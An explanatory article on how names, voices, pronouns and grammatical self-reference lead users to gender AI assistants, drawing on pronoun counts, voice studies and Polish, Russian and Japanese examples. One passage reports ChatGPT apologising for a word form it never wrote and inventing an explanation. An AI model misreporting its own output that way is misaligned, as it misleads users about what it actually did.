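# Gendered names and self-descriptions in AI assistants, and whether they can be neutralised

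## What are identity markers, and which ones do assistants carry?

AI assistants, which researchers often call conversational agents, are programs that answer people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Well-known examples are Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and OpenAI's ChatGPT. An assistant has no sex or social background, but users form an idea of what kind of being it is from its name, the way it refers to itself and, often, its voice. Most research on these cues concerns gender: which cues lead people to imagine a woman or a man, what effects this has, and whether designers can prevent it.

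A name alone can change how much people think a computer is worth. In *Status processes in human-computer interactions* (2014), participants worked on a gender-neutral task with a computerized partner named either James or Julie. The two computers performed identically, and participants rated their performance the same but estimated that the James computer cost more. The Institute for Gender and the Economy, in *Are computers named James worth more than computers named Julie*, put the gap at 25%. A comparison that changes one cue and keeps everything else the same is a swap test.

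### The basic terms

An identity marker is any feature of an assistant from which users infer a social identity, such as the name "James" or "Julie". An assistant's perceived gender is the gender users attribute to it, which may differ from the one its designer intended. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a deliberately ambiguous design, which people in Japan may take for a boy and people in the West for a woman.

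A persona is the character an assistant's makers design or instruct it to present. Self-reference covers the words an assistant uses for itself, including "I" and, in many languages, verb or adjective endings that mark gender. Self-description is anything in an assistant's answers that describes its own nature. When a user asked Alexa in 2021 whether it was human, it answered that it liked to imagine itself "a bit like an aurora borealis". The "I" in that reply is self-reference, and the comparison to an aurora is self-description.

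That example comes from *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021), which also distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. It uses "anthropomorphism" for human-like features or behaviour that designers put into a system, and "personification" for human qualities that users project onto it. The two diverge in the paper's data. To measure anthropomorphism, the researchers asked each of three assistants 100 questions, such as "Do you have kids?", and two annotators marked the replies that displayed sentience or claimed uniquely human activities. To measure personification, they counted the pronouns that users chose for each product in reviews and Reddit posts.

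Google Assistant gave human-like replies 47% of the time, compared with 22% for Alexa and 12% for Siri. But on Reddit, about 80% of the pronouns used for Google Assistant were "it", while 81% of those used for Siri were "she" or "her". Siri scored low partly because it failed to answer 63% of the questions, and a stock apology contains little that is human-like. Still, human-like replies clearly don't explain why people call one assistant "she" and another "it". The name is a likelier explanation, since Siri is a woman's first name and "Google Assistant" combines a company name with a job title.

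### The markers, from most to least explicit

The first identity marker users meet is the assistant's name, which they usually have to say aloud to get a response from a voice assistant. The next is the pronouns in the maker's own text. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that Amazon calls Alexa "she" in the same guidelines in which it denies that Alexa has a gender identity. Apple, by contrast, tells developers to avoid gendered pronouns for Siri.

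The next marker is voice, where pitch is the obvious cue. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. It also cites research in which some listeners regarded a female-voiced assistant as neutral, or as something different, rather than as female. So even an obvious marker doesn't determine the gender people perceive. Some assistants and robots also have a face or a body, for which Seaborn and colleagues list cues including facial features, shape, makeup, clothing and movement.

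An assistant's stated identity is its answer to a question like "What's your gender?" It ranks lower than these markers because most users will only see it if they ask, though it might seem more explicit than any of them.

Tone is harder to measure. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to measure one part of it, vocabulary, using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words with similar uses have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. For each assistant, they calculated the average similarity between the words in its replies and a list of female-associated words, then subtracted the average similarity to a list of male-associated words. All three assistants leaned female, but only by 0.002 to 0.010, on averages of about 0.15. Word choice is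 therefore probably not why users hear Siri as a woman.

The last marker is the role a company sells the product for. Occupations carry gender stereotypes, and users may apply them before the assistant has said anything. In the Live Science opinion piece *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa contrasts female-voiced household helpers with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a 2015 system for doctors that she says had a male voice. One medical product doesn't establish a pattern, but the example illustrates why role is difficult to study. Particular jobs tend to be paired with particular voices, so an observer can't easily tell which of the two users are responding to.

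### Where the names and voices came from

The three assistants that dominate the older research started out as follows.

| Assistant | Launch | Kind of name | Original default voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siri | 2011, on the iPhone 4S | Scandinavian woman's name | Female in the US and Australia, male in the UK |
| Alexa | 2014, with the Echo speaker | Woman's name | Female |
| Google Assistant | 2016 | Company name plus a job | Female |

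Siri's first American and Australian voices were female, but its first British voice was male, so the common claim that all three assistants began as women is only partly true of Siri. SlashGear's *This Is The Real Voice Behind Siri* names the speakers as Susan Bennett, Karen Jacobsen and Jon Briggs, respectively. They had all recorded their lines in 2005, and apparently none of them knew about Siri until it launched. By 2021 the default voice was female in 17 of Siri's 21 languages, according to Abercrombie and colleagues. That March, Apple announced that users would choose a voice at set-up instead of being given a default.

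Dag Kittlaus, co-founder of the start-up that Apple bought, came up with the name Siri. He has said that it means "beautiful woman who leads you to victory" in Norwegian, and that he had been saving it for a daughter but his first child was a boy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Steve Jobs didn't like the name 'Siri'* reports that Jobs wanted a different name but found no better one. SlashGear's *Here's How Apple Came Up With The Name 'Siri'* gives other reasons from Kittlaus's colleague Adam Cheyer: the word is short and easy to pronounce, means "secret" in Swahili, and resembles SRI, the laboratory where the project began.

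Amazon's explanation for the name "Alexa" is mostly about engineering. In Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016), David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices, said that the device must wake only when it hears its name, and that the hard consonant in the "x" helps with that. He said the name also refers to the ancient Library of Alexandria, as a source of all knowledge, and that it mattered for the personality it gives the persona. He did not mention gender as a reason, though in the same interview he corrected himself mid-sentence from "it'll work" to "she will work".

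That slip reflects a general problem. A name's documented origin is poor evidence of what people hear in it. Few people who say "Alexa" are thinking of a library. Alexa's popularity as a baby name spiked briefly after the launch and then had one of the sharpest declines of any popular name in recent years, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Killed the Name Alexa*. Parents may have disliked the association with a servant, or they may simply not have wanted to activate a speaker whenever they called their daughter. The decline is good evidence that people came to link the name with the product, but weaker evidence that they thought of the product as a woman.

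Google deliberately avoided giving its Assistant a personal name. In Business Insider's *Why Google's smart assistant doesn't have a name like Siri*, former creative director Jonathan Jarvis recalled long discussions at Google about whether to personify the assistant, though he left before Google chose the name. Beth Tsai, a policy director, later wrote in Google's post for the Assistant's fifth birthday that the name reflected the Assistant's lack of a particular gender.

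Although the assistant's name was neutral, its persona had a gender, a home state and an education. James Giangola, a persona designer at Google, wrote a backstory to help the actress who recorded the voice. According to Business Insider, the character was a woman from Colorado with a degree in art history who had won $100,000 on a children's version of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. She came from Colorado because the state lacks a distinctive accent, according to BGR (2018).

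By late 2026 the naming habits are more mixed. Apple calls its new version of Siri "Siri AI", which runs only on newer devices (Christoffel, 2026, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*). Users can adjust the voice's speed and enunciation to make it sound as natural or as robotic as they like (Greenbaum, 2026, *How To Unlock More Siri Voice Options In iOS 27*), though the more expressive and customizable voice requires the latest hardware (Godwin, 2026, *How to change Siri's voice*). Google's newer assistant, Gemini, shares its name with a constellation, and the ten voices Google gave it in 2024 are named after celestial bodies, such as Vega and Orbit. Françoise Beaufays, who led the work on speech, told Fast Company Middle East that her team "wanted to avoid gendered voices" (*As AI voices become more human, will stereotypes follow?*). ChatGPT's name is a technical label and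 Microsoft's Copilot has a job title, but Anthropic's Claude has a human first name, as Siri and Alexa do.

### Social rules applied to machines

The standard explanation for why people stereotype machines they know to be machines is called "computers are social actors". On this view, people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to a computer that gives enough of the right cues, even though they know it has no feelings or intentions. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues for the strongest version of this idea. It holds that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", that this applies to everyone, and that thinking about it will not make it go away.

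Nass, Moon and Green (1997) ran the first well-known test of whether people apply gender stereotypes to computers. They removed every suggestion of gender except the voice, and did not deceive participants about where the voices came from. A computer with a recorded male or female voice tutored forty people on "computers and technology" and "love and relationships". A second computer, with a different voice, then praised the tutor's performance. Participants found the praise more convincing in a male voice. They also thought a tutor with a female voice taught them more about relationships, and less about technology, than one with a male voice. Responses matched all three stereotypes the study tested. Afterwards, participants insisted that the voice had made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

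The original sample of forty people was small, and a newer study found a different result. Jones and Zellou, in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), rebuilt the tutoring session as an app with modern synthetic voices and recruited 85 students at a Californian university. Each student heard one topic from a female voice and the other from a male voice, took a recall test, and rated the tutor from 0 to 100 for competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. The gender of the voice had no detectable effect on any of these measures for either topic. This doesn't refute the original study, because the app had no second computer to give praise and so could only test the stereotype about topics. The facts also appeared on screen as text while the voice read them, which may have weakened the gender cue. But the result does mean that the effect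 is less universal than the 1996 book described.

The same students did respond to accent. The half who heard voices with a Spanish accent rated their tutors as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, although they remembered the facts just as well.

A single marker, such as an accent, can signal several identities at once. Voices convey age and region. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* asks why so many people want to hear a younger woman with no discernible accent. It also mentions the English butler, a stereotype of class as much as of gender or nation. Users hear race as well. When OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices in 2024, those who had chosen it got a replacement that they heard as Black, and some complained in openly racist terms, according to a user quoted in Fast Company Middle East. There are far fewer studies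 of these other identities than of gender, so most of the evidence on how markers work is about women and men.

### Four things "neutralise" can mean

Neutralising a marker means removing its effect, but people who call for neutral assistants may mean its effect on any of four things.

An assistant can be gender-neutral in four senses. The first concerns perceived gender. An assistant is neutral in this sense if users do not think of it as a man or a woman, which was the aim of naming voices after stars. The second concerns the model's answers. A persona is neutral in this sense if the model gives the same advice on, say, a salary negotiation whether it is told to present itself as James or as Julie. The third concerns how people treat the assistant, and requires that they trust it, pay for it and insult it to the same degree under either name. The fourth concerns beliefs about people. UNESCO's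 2019 report on female-voiced assistants raised the concern that households who order "her" about will come to expect deference from women. Such a change in beliefs is called stereotype spillover, and a design is neutral in this sense if it causes none.

Neutralising an assistant in one of these senses does not neutralise it in the others. James and Julie performed identically, so the name had no effect on the machine's output. Participants treated the two equally in their ratings but still priced Julie lower. Conversely, students treated the voices in Jones and Zellou's app alike, even though the voices were recognisably those of a woman and a man.

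*Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) describes Stanford research in which participants reacted to an autonomous vehicle named "Miuu". The researchers found that gender-neutral technology might avoid stereotypes, but that people feel less attached to it. If that holds for assistants, companies have a commercial reason to keep gender cues in a product even while they deny that it has a gender.

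## Does a gendered name still count when the maker says the product has no gender?

By 2021 Amazon, Apple and Google all held that their assistants had no gender, but most users of Alexa and Siri apparently still called them "she". Amazon told outside developers that it personified Alexa as an artificial intelligence, without a body or a gender identity. Apple's guidelines ruled out "she" and "him" for Siri. Google advised developers of voice apps for its Assistant not to give those apps a gender, though it conceded that users would probably project human features onto even a neutral design.

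When Abercrombie and colleagues asked Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri about their gender in April 2021, all three said they had none. Siri described itself as "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". The answers about being human were less firm. Siri called itself software, but Google Assistant answered "Are you human?" with "I've been told I'm personable" and a winking emoji.

Alexa's answer was scripted. Amazon's guide for developers, *The Alexa Personality*, shows it beside a smiling face as the correct reply, and shows "I'm female in character" beside a frowning one. The rejected reply is arguably more informative. Software has no sex, but a character can be female, as a cartoon mouse can, and users deal with the character. Amazon is also inconsistent on this point, since it introduces these rules by explaining how it wants to present "the gender of Alexa".

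### What users called the assistants

Abercrombie and colleagues counted the pronouns that users chose for the three assistants. In March 2021 they collected 39,123 English-language texts: product reviews from Amazon and Google Play, and posts from the assistants' Reddit forums. They used a coreference resolver, a program that works out which noun a pronoun stands for, to find the pronouns that referred to the assistant. They counted "they" only where it referred to a single assistant. The table gives each pronoun's percentage share.

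| Assistant | Source | she/her | he/him | they/them | it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70.10 | 0.00 | 3.61 | 26.80 |
| Alexa | Google Play | 76.52 | 0.11 | 2.93 | 20.43 |
| Alexa | Reddit | 74.70 | 0.48 | 4.92 | 19.90 |
| Google Assistant | Google Play | 36.78 | 6.20 | 3.31 | 55.37 |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 11.24 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 80.47 |
| Siri | Reddit | 81.22 | 6.09 | 3.05 | 10.66 |

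These are shares of pronouns, not of users, although the paper mistakenly says that up to 76.5% of users call Alexa "her". The difference matters because people who are fond of a product write more about it. Suppose nine reviewers each write "it" once and a tenth writes "she" eleven times. "She" then makes up 55% of the pronouns, but only 10% of the reviewers used it. The table also leaves out reviewers who used no pronoun for the product, such as those who wrote only "works well".

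The number of pronouns is also probably much smaller than the number of texts. The four Reddit percentages for Google Assistant exactly match counts of 136, 19, 8 and 6 out of 169, and the percentages for Siri fit a total of 197. If those are the real totals, three Siri users who each wrote "she" ten times could have raised the share of "she" for Siri by about three points.

Siri's lead over Alexa, 81% to 75%, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. But both are so far above Google Assistant's 11% on the same site that sampling error can't explain the gap.

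All three makers had denied that their assistants had a gender, so a denial wasn't enough to stop people saying "she". It is harder to tell whether the denials had any effect, because nobody ran the same count before them. The nearest equivalent is a small hand count of Alexa reviews by Purington and colleagues in 2017, cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found a roughly even split between personal pronouns and "it". By 2021, "it" made up about a quarter of the pronouns in Amazon reviews. The methods differ too much to show that "she" became more common, but there is no sign that users were moving towards "it".

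Apple's rule against gendered pronouns also had no visible effect on the people who wrote about Siri. This is unsurprising, since the rule is written for developers and few users will have read it.

A pronoun is also weak evidence of what someone believes. One Amazon reviewer explicitly personified Alexa, defending the use of "her" on the grounds that "she is more than just a device". But the researchers also scored the Reddit posts for emotional tone, using software that counts words from set categories. Siri had the highest share of "she" but scored only 42, against 60 for Alexa and 55 for Google Assistant. People wrote about Siri most coolly, mainly to discuss whether it worked, and for many of them "she" may have been little more than a habit of speech.

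### Was it the name?

Abercrombie and colleagues draw two conflicting conclusions about names. When presenting the count, they write that people see the assistants as female "irrespective of their names and branding". In their discussion, they write that people mostly call Google Assistant "it", probably because its name has no gender. The table supports the second conclusion much better.

The comparison doesn't prove this, though. Google Assistant had a female voice by default, as Alexa did, so a female voice alone evidently doesn't make "she" 75% of the pronouns people use. But the two products also differed in their makers, their users and what people used them for. The users alone can make a large difference. "She" made up 37% of the pronouns for Google Assistant on Google Play and 11% on Reddit, although the name and default voice were the same.

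The table also suggests that voice mattered. When people did give Google Assistant a gender, they chose "she" about six times as often as "he" on Google Play and three times as often on Reddit. The name "Google Assistant" doesn't suggest a woman, so the idea must have come from somewhere else, most likely the voice. Siri and Google Assistant both offered a male voice, and "he" made up about 6% of the pronouns for Siri, and for Google Assistant on Google Play. Alexa had only a female voice, and "he" never reached 0.5%. The numbers behind these percentages are small, and nobody outside the companies knows how many users had picked a male voice, but the pattern would fit people matching the pronoun to the voice they hear.

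Siri further complicates the argument that an assistant's name gives it a gender. It is a woman's name in Scandinavia, but few English speakers would have known that in 2011, so most must have learned that "Siri" was a "she" from the American voice, the publicity or other people. They may then have come to associate the name itself with a woman.

"Google Assistant" also differs from "Alexa" in being neither a woman's name nor a personal name. English speakers readily call an assistant "it" when its name is a description. They might find that harder if the product were called Bob or had an invented name of no particular gender. The 2021 data can't separate the effect of a woman's name from the effect of having a personal name.

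An experiment could separate the effect of the name from the effects of the voice and the denial. Researchers would give people the same assistant under one of four names, assigned at random: a woman's name, a man's name, an invented name or a plain label such as "Voice Assistant". Half of each group would hear a female voice and half a male one. Half of the people in each of these eight groups would also hear the assistant say that it has no gender, making sixteen groups. After a week, participants would describe the assistant in their own words, and the researchers would count how many people wrote "she", rather than how many times the word appeared. Comparing names within one voice would show the effect of the name. Comparing people who heard the denial with people who didn't, under the same name and voice, would show the effect of the denial, which pronoun counts from the open internet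 can't measure.

Cheaper versions could use existing products. Amazon's *How to Interact with Alexa* lists "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer" as alternative wake words, the words that make the device start listening. Assigning wake words to households at random would change the name people say aloud while keeping the voice the same, although the box would still say Alexa. With Siri, the name stayed the same while the voice differed, because the original default voice was male in Britain and female in the United States. If British users from those years called Siri "he", the voice influenced them more than the name did.

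### What the assistants' own words contributed

Abercrombie and colleagues also looked at what assistants say besides denying that they have a gender. They took 300 questions at random from Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations in which people play assigned characters, and kept the 100 that made sense on their own. The human-likeness scores of 47% for Google Assistant, 22% for Alexa and 12% for Siri are based on replies to these questions. Because the questions are the kind people ask each other, such as "What is your favourite school subject?", the scores describe how an assistant handles small talk, not tasks such as setting a timer.

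The two annotators did not always agree on what counted as human-like. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.76 for Alexa but only 0.55 for Google Assistant. Google's writers seem to have made the classification difficult on purpose. In one reply, the assistant cried for help, saying it was stuck inside a device, then said it was joking and liked it there.

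Siri scored low partly because it failed to answer 63% of the questions, compared with 43% for Alexa and 8% for Google Assistant. If none of those non-answers counted as human-like, Siri sounded like a person in about 32% of the answers it did give to personal questions, compared with about 39% for Alexa and 51% for Google Assistant.

This matters for the denial because English has no comfortable pronoun for a person without a gender. "It" is for things, and singular "they" made up less than 5% of the pronouns in every row of the table. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a person will therefore tend to say "he" or "she", whatever the assistant has said about its gender. The researchers similarly suggest that human-like replies may lead people to personify assistants and then to gender them. Their results count against a simple version of this, since people most often used "it" for Google's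 assistant, which was the most human-like. At most, human-like replies make users readier to act on a gender cue from elsewhere.

Amazon put a lot of work into such replies. Xconomy's *Hey Alexa, What's in a Name?* (2018) describes a team whose job was to build Alexa's personality, and a contest in which university teams built chatbots to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some of the scripts in Amazon's guide make Alexa sound human even as they deny that it is. If a user proposes marriage, Alexa replies that it doesn't want to be tied down and is "amorphous by nature". If a user asks about a crush, Alexa says it is a bit sentimental and that its first was R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot. Amazon's stated purpose is to make clear that an AI has no human love interests. That may well work, but the joke relies on users imagining Alexa as someone who could have had a crush.

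The other analysis was the word-embedding measure, on which all three assistants leaned very slightly female. Let O be the set of distinct words in an assistant's replies, leaving out very common ones, and let A be either the female word list F or the male word list M. The similarity between the replies and a list is:

cos(O, A) = the mean of cos(o, a) over every word o in O and every word a in A

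The lean towards female language is then cos(O, F) − cos(O, M), which is 0.1588 − 0.1490 = 0.0098 for Google Assistant, 0.0040 for Alexa and 0.0016 for Siri. The researchers compare these differences with the similarity between the two word lists, 0.3209, which is about 33 to 200 times as large. They conclude that the assistants' words hardly lean towards female language.

That is probably right, but the measure would have missed a lot. It averages over every word, so a few strongly gendered ones barely affect the result. In a set of 500 words, one that leaned female by 0.3 would move the average by only 0.0006. The measure also ignores context, so "I am not a woman" would push the score towards female. A lean of under 0.01 could also come from the word lists themselves, since the female list includes "sexy" and the male list has no equivalent. It would be better to compare the result with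 the score of ordinary text on the same test than with the similarity between the lists.

Abercrombie and colleagues also compared the assistants' style with the lines of female and male film characters across 90 categories of words. All three assistants were slightly closer to the women. Alexa, for example, scored 0.81 against the women's lines and 0.79 against the men's. This adds very little, because the assistants didn't talk much like either group. On adjectives, one of the categories that best separated female from male scripts, the women's lines scored 23.6 and the men's 22.4, while the assistants scored between 1.6 and 5.7.

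Alexa's scripts were already close to gender-neutral and people still said "she", so the cue was most likely in the name or the voice. Amazon therefore had little gendered wording to remove. Adding the line "I don't have a gender" changes neither the name nor the voice, and users hear it only if they ask. The researchers advised companies that give assistants human-like and gendered characters not to claim the opposite. They also suggested making assistants in servile roles male by default, as the BBC had done with an assistant called Beeb.

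### Other chatbots, and people called Alexa

Gendered names were common well beyond the three best-known assistants. Feine and colleagues (2020) used software to infer the gender of 1,375 text chatbots from their names, pictures and the pronouns in their descriptions. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, who cite the work, more than 75% presented as female. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) looked at 100 systems and also found more female than male. Both studies counted designers' choices and did not measure how many users noticed them. Most of these bots came before ChatGPT, so the proportions may be quite different now.

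Abercrombie and colleagues also cite a campaign called "Alexa is a human", through which people named Alexa have reported sexist abuse and harassment for sharing the product's name. These reports are good evidence that this happens, but they can't reliably show how often. Someone who barks "Alexa, turn off the lights" at a colleague called Alexa doesn't need to believe that the speaker at home is a woman. The joke depends only on the name and the habit of giving it orders, so stating that the product has no gender doesn't prevent it.

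Amazon's marketing rules strengthen that association. Amazon requires every request in an advertisement to open with "Alexa", and prefers commands to questions. It does forbid advertisers to show anyone abusing the device. It also forbids shouting, on the grounds that this makes voice control look less useful. Changing the wake word to "Computer" would help a woman called Alexa in her own home, but not at work or in other people's homes.

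### What the makers say now

Since 2021 Amazon's rules for other companies have become stricter, or at least more consistent. In the version Abercrombie and colleagues quoted, Amazon wrote that Alexa isn't a person "but she has a persona". Amazon's current guide has the same sentence without "she". The guide also bars other organisations from calling Alexa "she" or "her", because this had led to a lot of marketing that reinforced negative stereotypes. Amazon's brand guidelines add that developers should call Alexa a "voice AI" and never an "assistant".

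Amazon doesn't follow these rules itself. Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+, the version built on large language models, as a "next-generation assistant" and called it "she" from the first paragraph on. The company kept the pronouns when it updated the announcement in July 2026. Users can now choose between four personality styles, including "Sweet" and "Sassy", that "shape her tone". On a page about the new features, Amazon switches from "she" to "it" within a few lines. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Fortune (2025) that "she's the best DJ on the planet" and compared the product to a butler and a personal assistant. The reporter wrote "it" and noted in brackets that Panay says "her".

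Amazon contradicts itself about more than pronouns. Its guide tells developers to avoid making Alexa seem subservient, but its own announcement promises that "she's there when you need her, and disappears when you don't". Different departments may have written the two texts. But Amazon also says that it presents Alexa's gender to build affinity, and calling the product "she" would serve that aim. Either way, Amazon itself disregards its denial that Alexa has a gender, so it makes little sense to ask whether users do.

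Apple has been much more disciplined. Apple's *Editorial guidelines* advise developers to repeat the word "Siri" instead of using a pronoun, and Apple does the same in its text about Siri AI, which makes the prose somewhat clumsier. Saleem, writing for the technology site Wccftech in June 2026, reported that Apple also tells Siri AI that it is software, with no emotions, body, gender, nationality or personal history. This rules out the kind of backstory that Google once wrote for its Assistant. But Apple has kept the name and never translates it, so Norwegians and Swedes still address the product by a name that living women have.

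Anthropic uses "it" for Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the pronoun does not mean they consider Claude "a mere object". They use the word "in a special sense", for a new kind of entity that existing words don't fit well. They add that the company is "not wedded" to the pronoun, that it may be the wrong choice, and that Claude may come to prefer something else during training, even though Anthropic isn't aiming for that.

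This reasoning is about whether Claude is something or someone, not whether Claude is male or female, although in English "it" avoids that question too. The rest of the persona is strongly human-like. Askell and colleagues hope for warmth and a playful wit, and say that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. Claude is also a human name, usually a man's in English, though in French it is used for women too.

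That makes Claude a useful case for the question the 2021 count left open. Google Assistant had human-like replies but a descriptive label rather than a personal name, and people mostly referred to it as "it". Claude has a human-like persona and a personal name, but its maker uses "it". Many users should say "he" if the name decides the pronoun, or "it" if they follow the maker. No pronoun count on the scale of the 2021 one seems to exist for Claude, ChatGPT or the new versions of Alexa and Siri, so nobody yet knows which pronoun users choose.

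## What happens when an assistant says "I" in a language that marks gender?

An English-speaking assistant can say that it has no gender and then talk about itself without contradiction, because "I did" is the same for everyone. In Polish, a man says "zrobiłem" for "I did" and a woman says "zrobiłam", so the assistant can contradict itself in the next sentence. Polish speakers usually leave out the word for "I" because the verb ending already identifies the speaker, so a neutral pronoun doesn't solve the problem either.

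### How grammar forces the choice

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and other words in the sentence change form to match. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) gives the Polish words for plum (feminine), tomato (masculine) and apple (neuter) as examples. The gender of these nouns doesn't mean that people think of the objects as male or female. But when people talk about themselves, the forms match their own gender, so listeners learn the speaker's gender.

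Languages differ in where they mark the speaker's gender. Spanish marks it on many adjectives but not on verbs, so a man who is delighted says "estoy encantado" and a woman says "estoy encantada". Russian marks it on verbs in the past tense, where "I found" is "ya nashyol" for a man and "ya nashla" for a woman. Hindi also marks it in the present tense. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives the pair "karta" and "karti", the masculine and feminine forms of "do".

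A language model writes its answer in pieces, choosing each to fit the text so far. The masculine "zrobiłem" and feminine "zrobiłam" (both "I did") begin identically, so the gender a model uses for itself may depend on a couple of letters. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that a model has no stable grammatical "I" and reconstructs one from context, often by copying the user's forms or switching between genders. Polish also uses masculine nouns for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender, and Wróblewska and Żuk point out that models trained on Polish text learn to do the same.

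### Which forms assistants choose

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*, by Karolina Drożdż, reports that when asked about its gender, ChatGPT said it was an artificial intelligence and not a physical being. But when Drożdż asked for help choosing a cosmetic, it offered to pick out some creams and used a feminine form for itself. When she asked why, ChatGPT replied that it chose the form according to context and that Polish often associates feminine forms "with helping and advising". It said the masculine would suit "neutral or technical" situations better.

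Drożdż concludes that ChatGPT is a woman when the subject is beauty and a man when it is science. But she only saw it use feminine forms when discussing beauty. The claim about science comes from ChatGPT's own explanation, which is weak evidence. When a model is asked to explain its wording, it generates new text that may not describe what produced the original word. It can easily produce a plausible reason, because people have written so much about gender and language. A simpler possibility is that Drożdż used feminine forms about herself and ChatGPT copied them.

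Such explanations can be badly wrong, as a Russian example shows. In *Complaint Regarding Role Logic Violation in ChatGPT (Plus Subscription)*, a subscriber called Stas describes setting ChatGPT up as a female character. When it reported what it had found out about a Superman comic, it used the masculine "nashyol" instead of the correct feminine "nashla". It then apologised repeatedly for having written "nashla", which it never had, and explained at length why that form was a mistake.

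El Cronista's *ChatGPT es hombre o mujer* reports that ChatGPT says in Spanish that it is neither a man nor a woman. One Spanish-speaking user nevertheless complained that it wrote the masculine "estoy encantado", although it calls itself an "inteligencia artificial" and "inteligencia" is a feminine noun. The complaint is fair, but the argument about the noun doesn't quite work. A man can call himself "una persona", which is also feminine, and still say "estoy encantado". ChatGPT could also call itself a "modelo", which is masculine. Spanish grammar doesn't determine which gender a program should use for itself, and Spanish speakers traditionally use the masculine when they don't know the gender.

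In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the forms assistants use for themselves in Polish, Russian, Spanish, Hebrew, Hindi or Arabic, though a small study of Hebrew, Hindi or Arabic could easily have gone unnoticed. Dawidek gives examples but no counts, and writes that the question needs a separate study of longer conversations.

The nearest thing to a count of how assistants gender "I" comes from their translations of other people's writing. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2024), in *Gender and bias in Amazon review translations*, examined Russian and Croatian translations of 196 English product reviews. The English text almost never revealed the reviewer's gender, but about two thirds of the translations did. Professional translators, students, translation programs and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) all used the masculine more than the feminine, and the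 skew was strongest in the machine translations. Almost none of ChatGPT's gendered Russian reviews were feminine. The paper gives the share as 0.5%, but that can't be quite right, because ChatGPT used the feminine for both reviews whose author was clearly a woman, and two out of roughly 130 is about 1.5%.

The product also mattered. Human translators used feminine forms in nearly all the beauty reviews and in none of the musical instrument reviews. The translation programs and ChatGPT showed the same pattern, though they used the feminine less often. This makes Drożdż's story about the creams more believable, but a model translating a stranger's review isn't talking about itself, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

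A newer model, GPT-4.5, also introduced a gender that nobody had asked for. Nikolova Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Adapt Itself to the Language Used*, asked it for two sentences about summer and autumn. The English version has no "I", but the Bulgarian one has a narrator who lost the summer before learning to hold on to it, and the verb for "learnt" is masculine. This is only one sentence, spoken by an invented character, and the researchers, who were studying cultural adaptation, didn't comment on the gender.

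*Pushback in a Haystack* systematically varied the grammatical gender of the user's words. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of their Hindi and German prompts and searched the replies for phrases expressing praise, refutation and similar responses. The results were nearly the same for both versions. The researchers did not count how often the models used each gender for themselves.

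Such a count would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could ask an assistant about face cream in some conversations and about power drills in others, with the user writing as a woman, as a man or without any gendered forms. They would record whether the assistant used feminine forms, masculine forms or neither for itself. Copying would explain what Drożdż saw if the assistant's gender followed the user's, while her own explanation would be much more plausible if it followed the product.

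### Ten ways to write "I" in Japanese

Japanese verbs don't show the speaker's gender, but the language has many words for "I", and most suggest something about the speaker. Teachers and textbooks push boys towards "boku" and girls towards "watashi". Other pronouns suggest age, region or formality.

In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) tested whether these associations carry over to ChatGPT. They compared ten versions of "I". Two were the word "watashi", written as 私 in kanji (characters borrowed from Chinese) and as わたし in hiragana (a phonetic script). The other eight were atashi, boku, ore, watakushi, atakushi, uchi, jibun and washi.

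In August 2023, the researchers recruited 201 people online, 99 from Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and 102 from Kinki, which includes Osaka and Kyoto. The participants included 121 women and 79 men, and 132 had never used a chat AI. Each person watched ten silent videos of about 30 seconds in random order. In the videos, a user asked "the AI" about Mount Fuji and what sushi it liked, and had it tell a story about a day at the seaside. The researchers had told ChatGPT which pronoun to use, to include it in every reply, and to end its sentences politely. The rest of the conversation was nearly the same across the videos.

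After each video, participants said whether the AI seemed feminine, masculine, a mixture of the two or neither. They also chose an age group, rated how similar the AI was to themselves, and described the kind of person it brought to mind.

The researchers expected 私 to be neutral, since people of all genders use it in public. Most participants called it mixed or genderless, but some called it feminine, and few called it masculine. Writing the same word in hiragana made the AI seem more feminine, and "atashi" made it seem more feminine still. Participants judged both "boku" and "ore" masculine, with no difference between them, although "ore" has the more masculine reputation.

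To compare pronouns, Fujii and colleagues used the chi-square statistic:

χ² = the sum of (o − e)² / e over the possible answers

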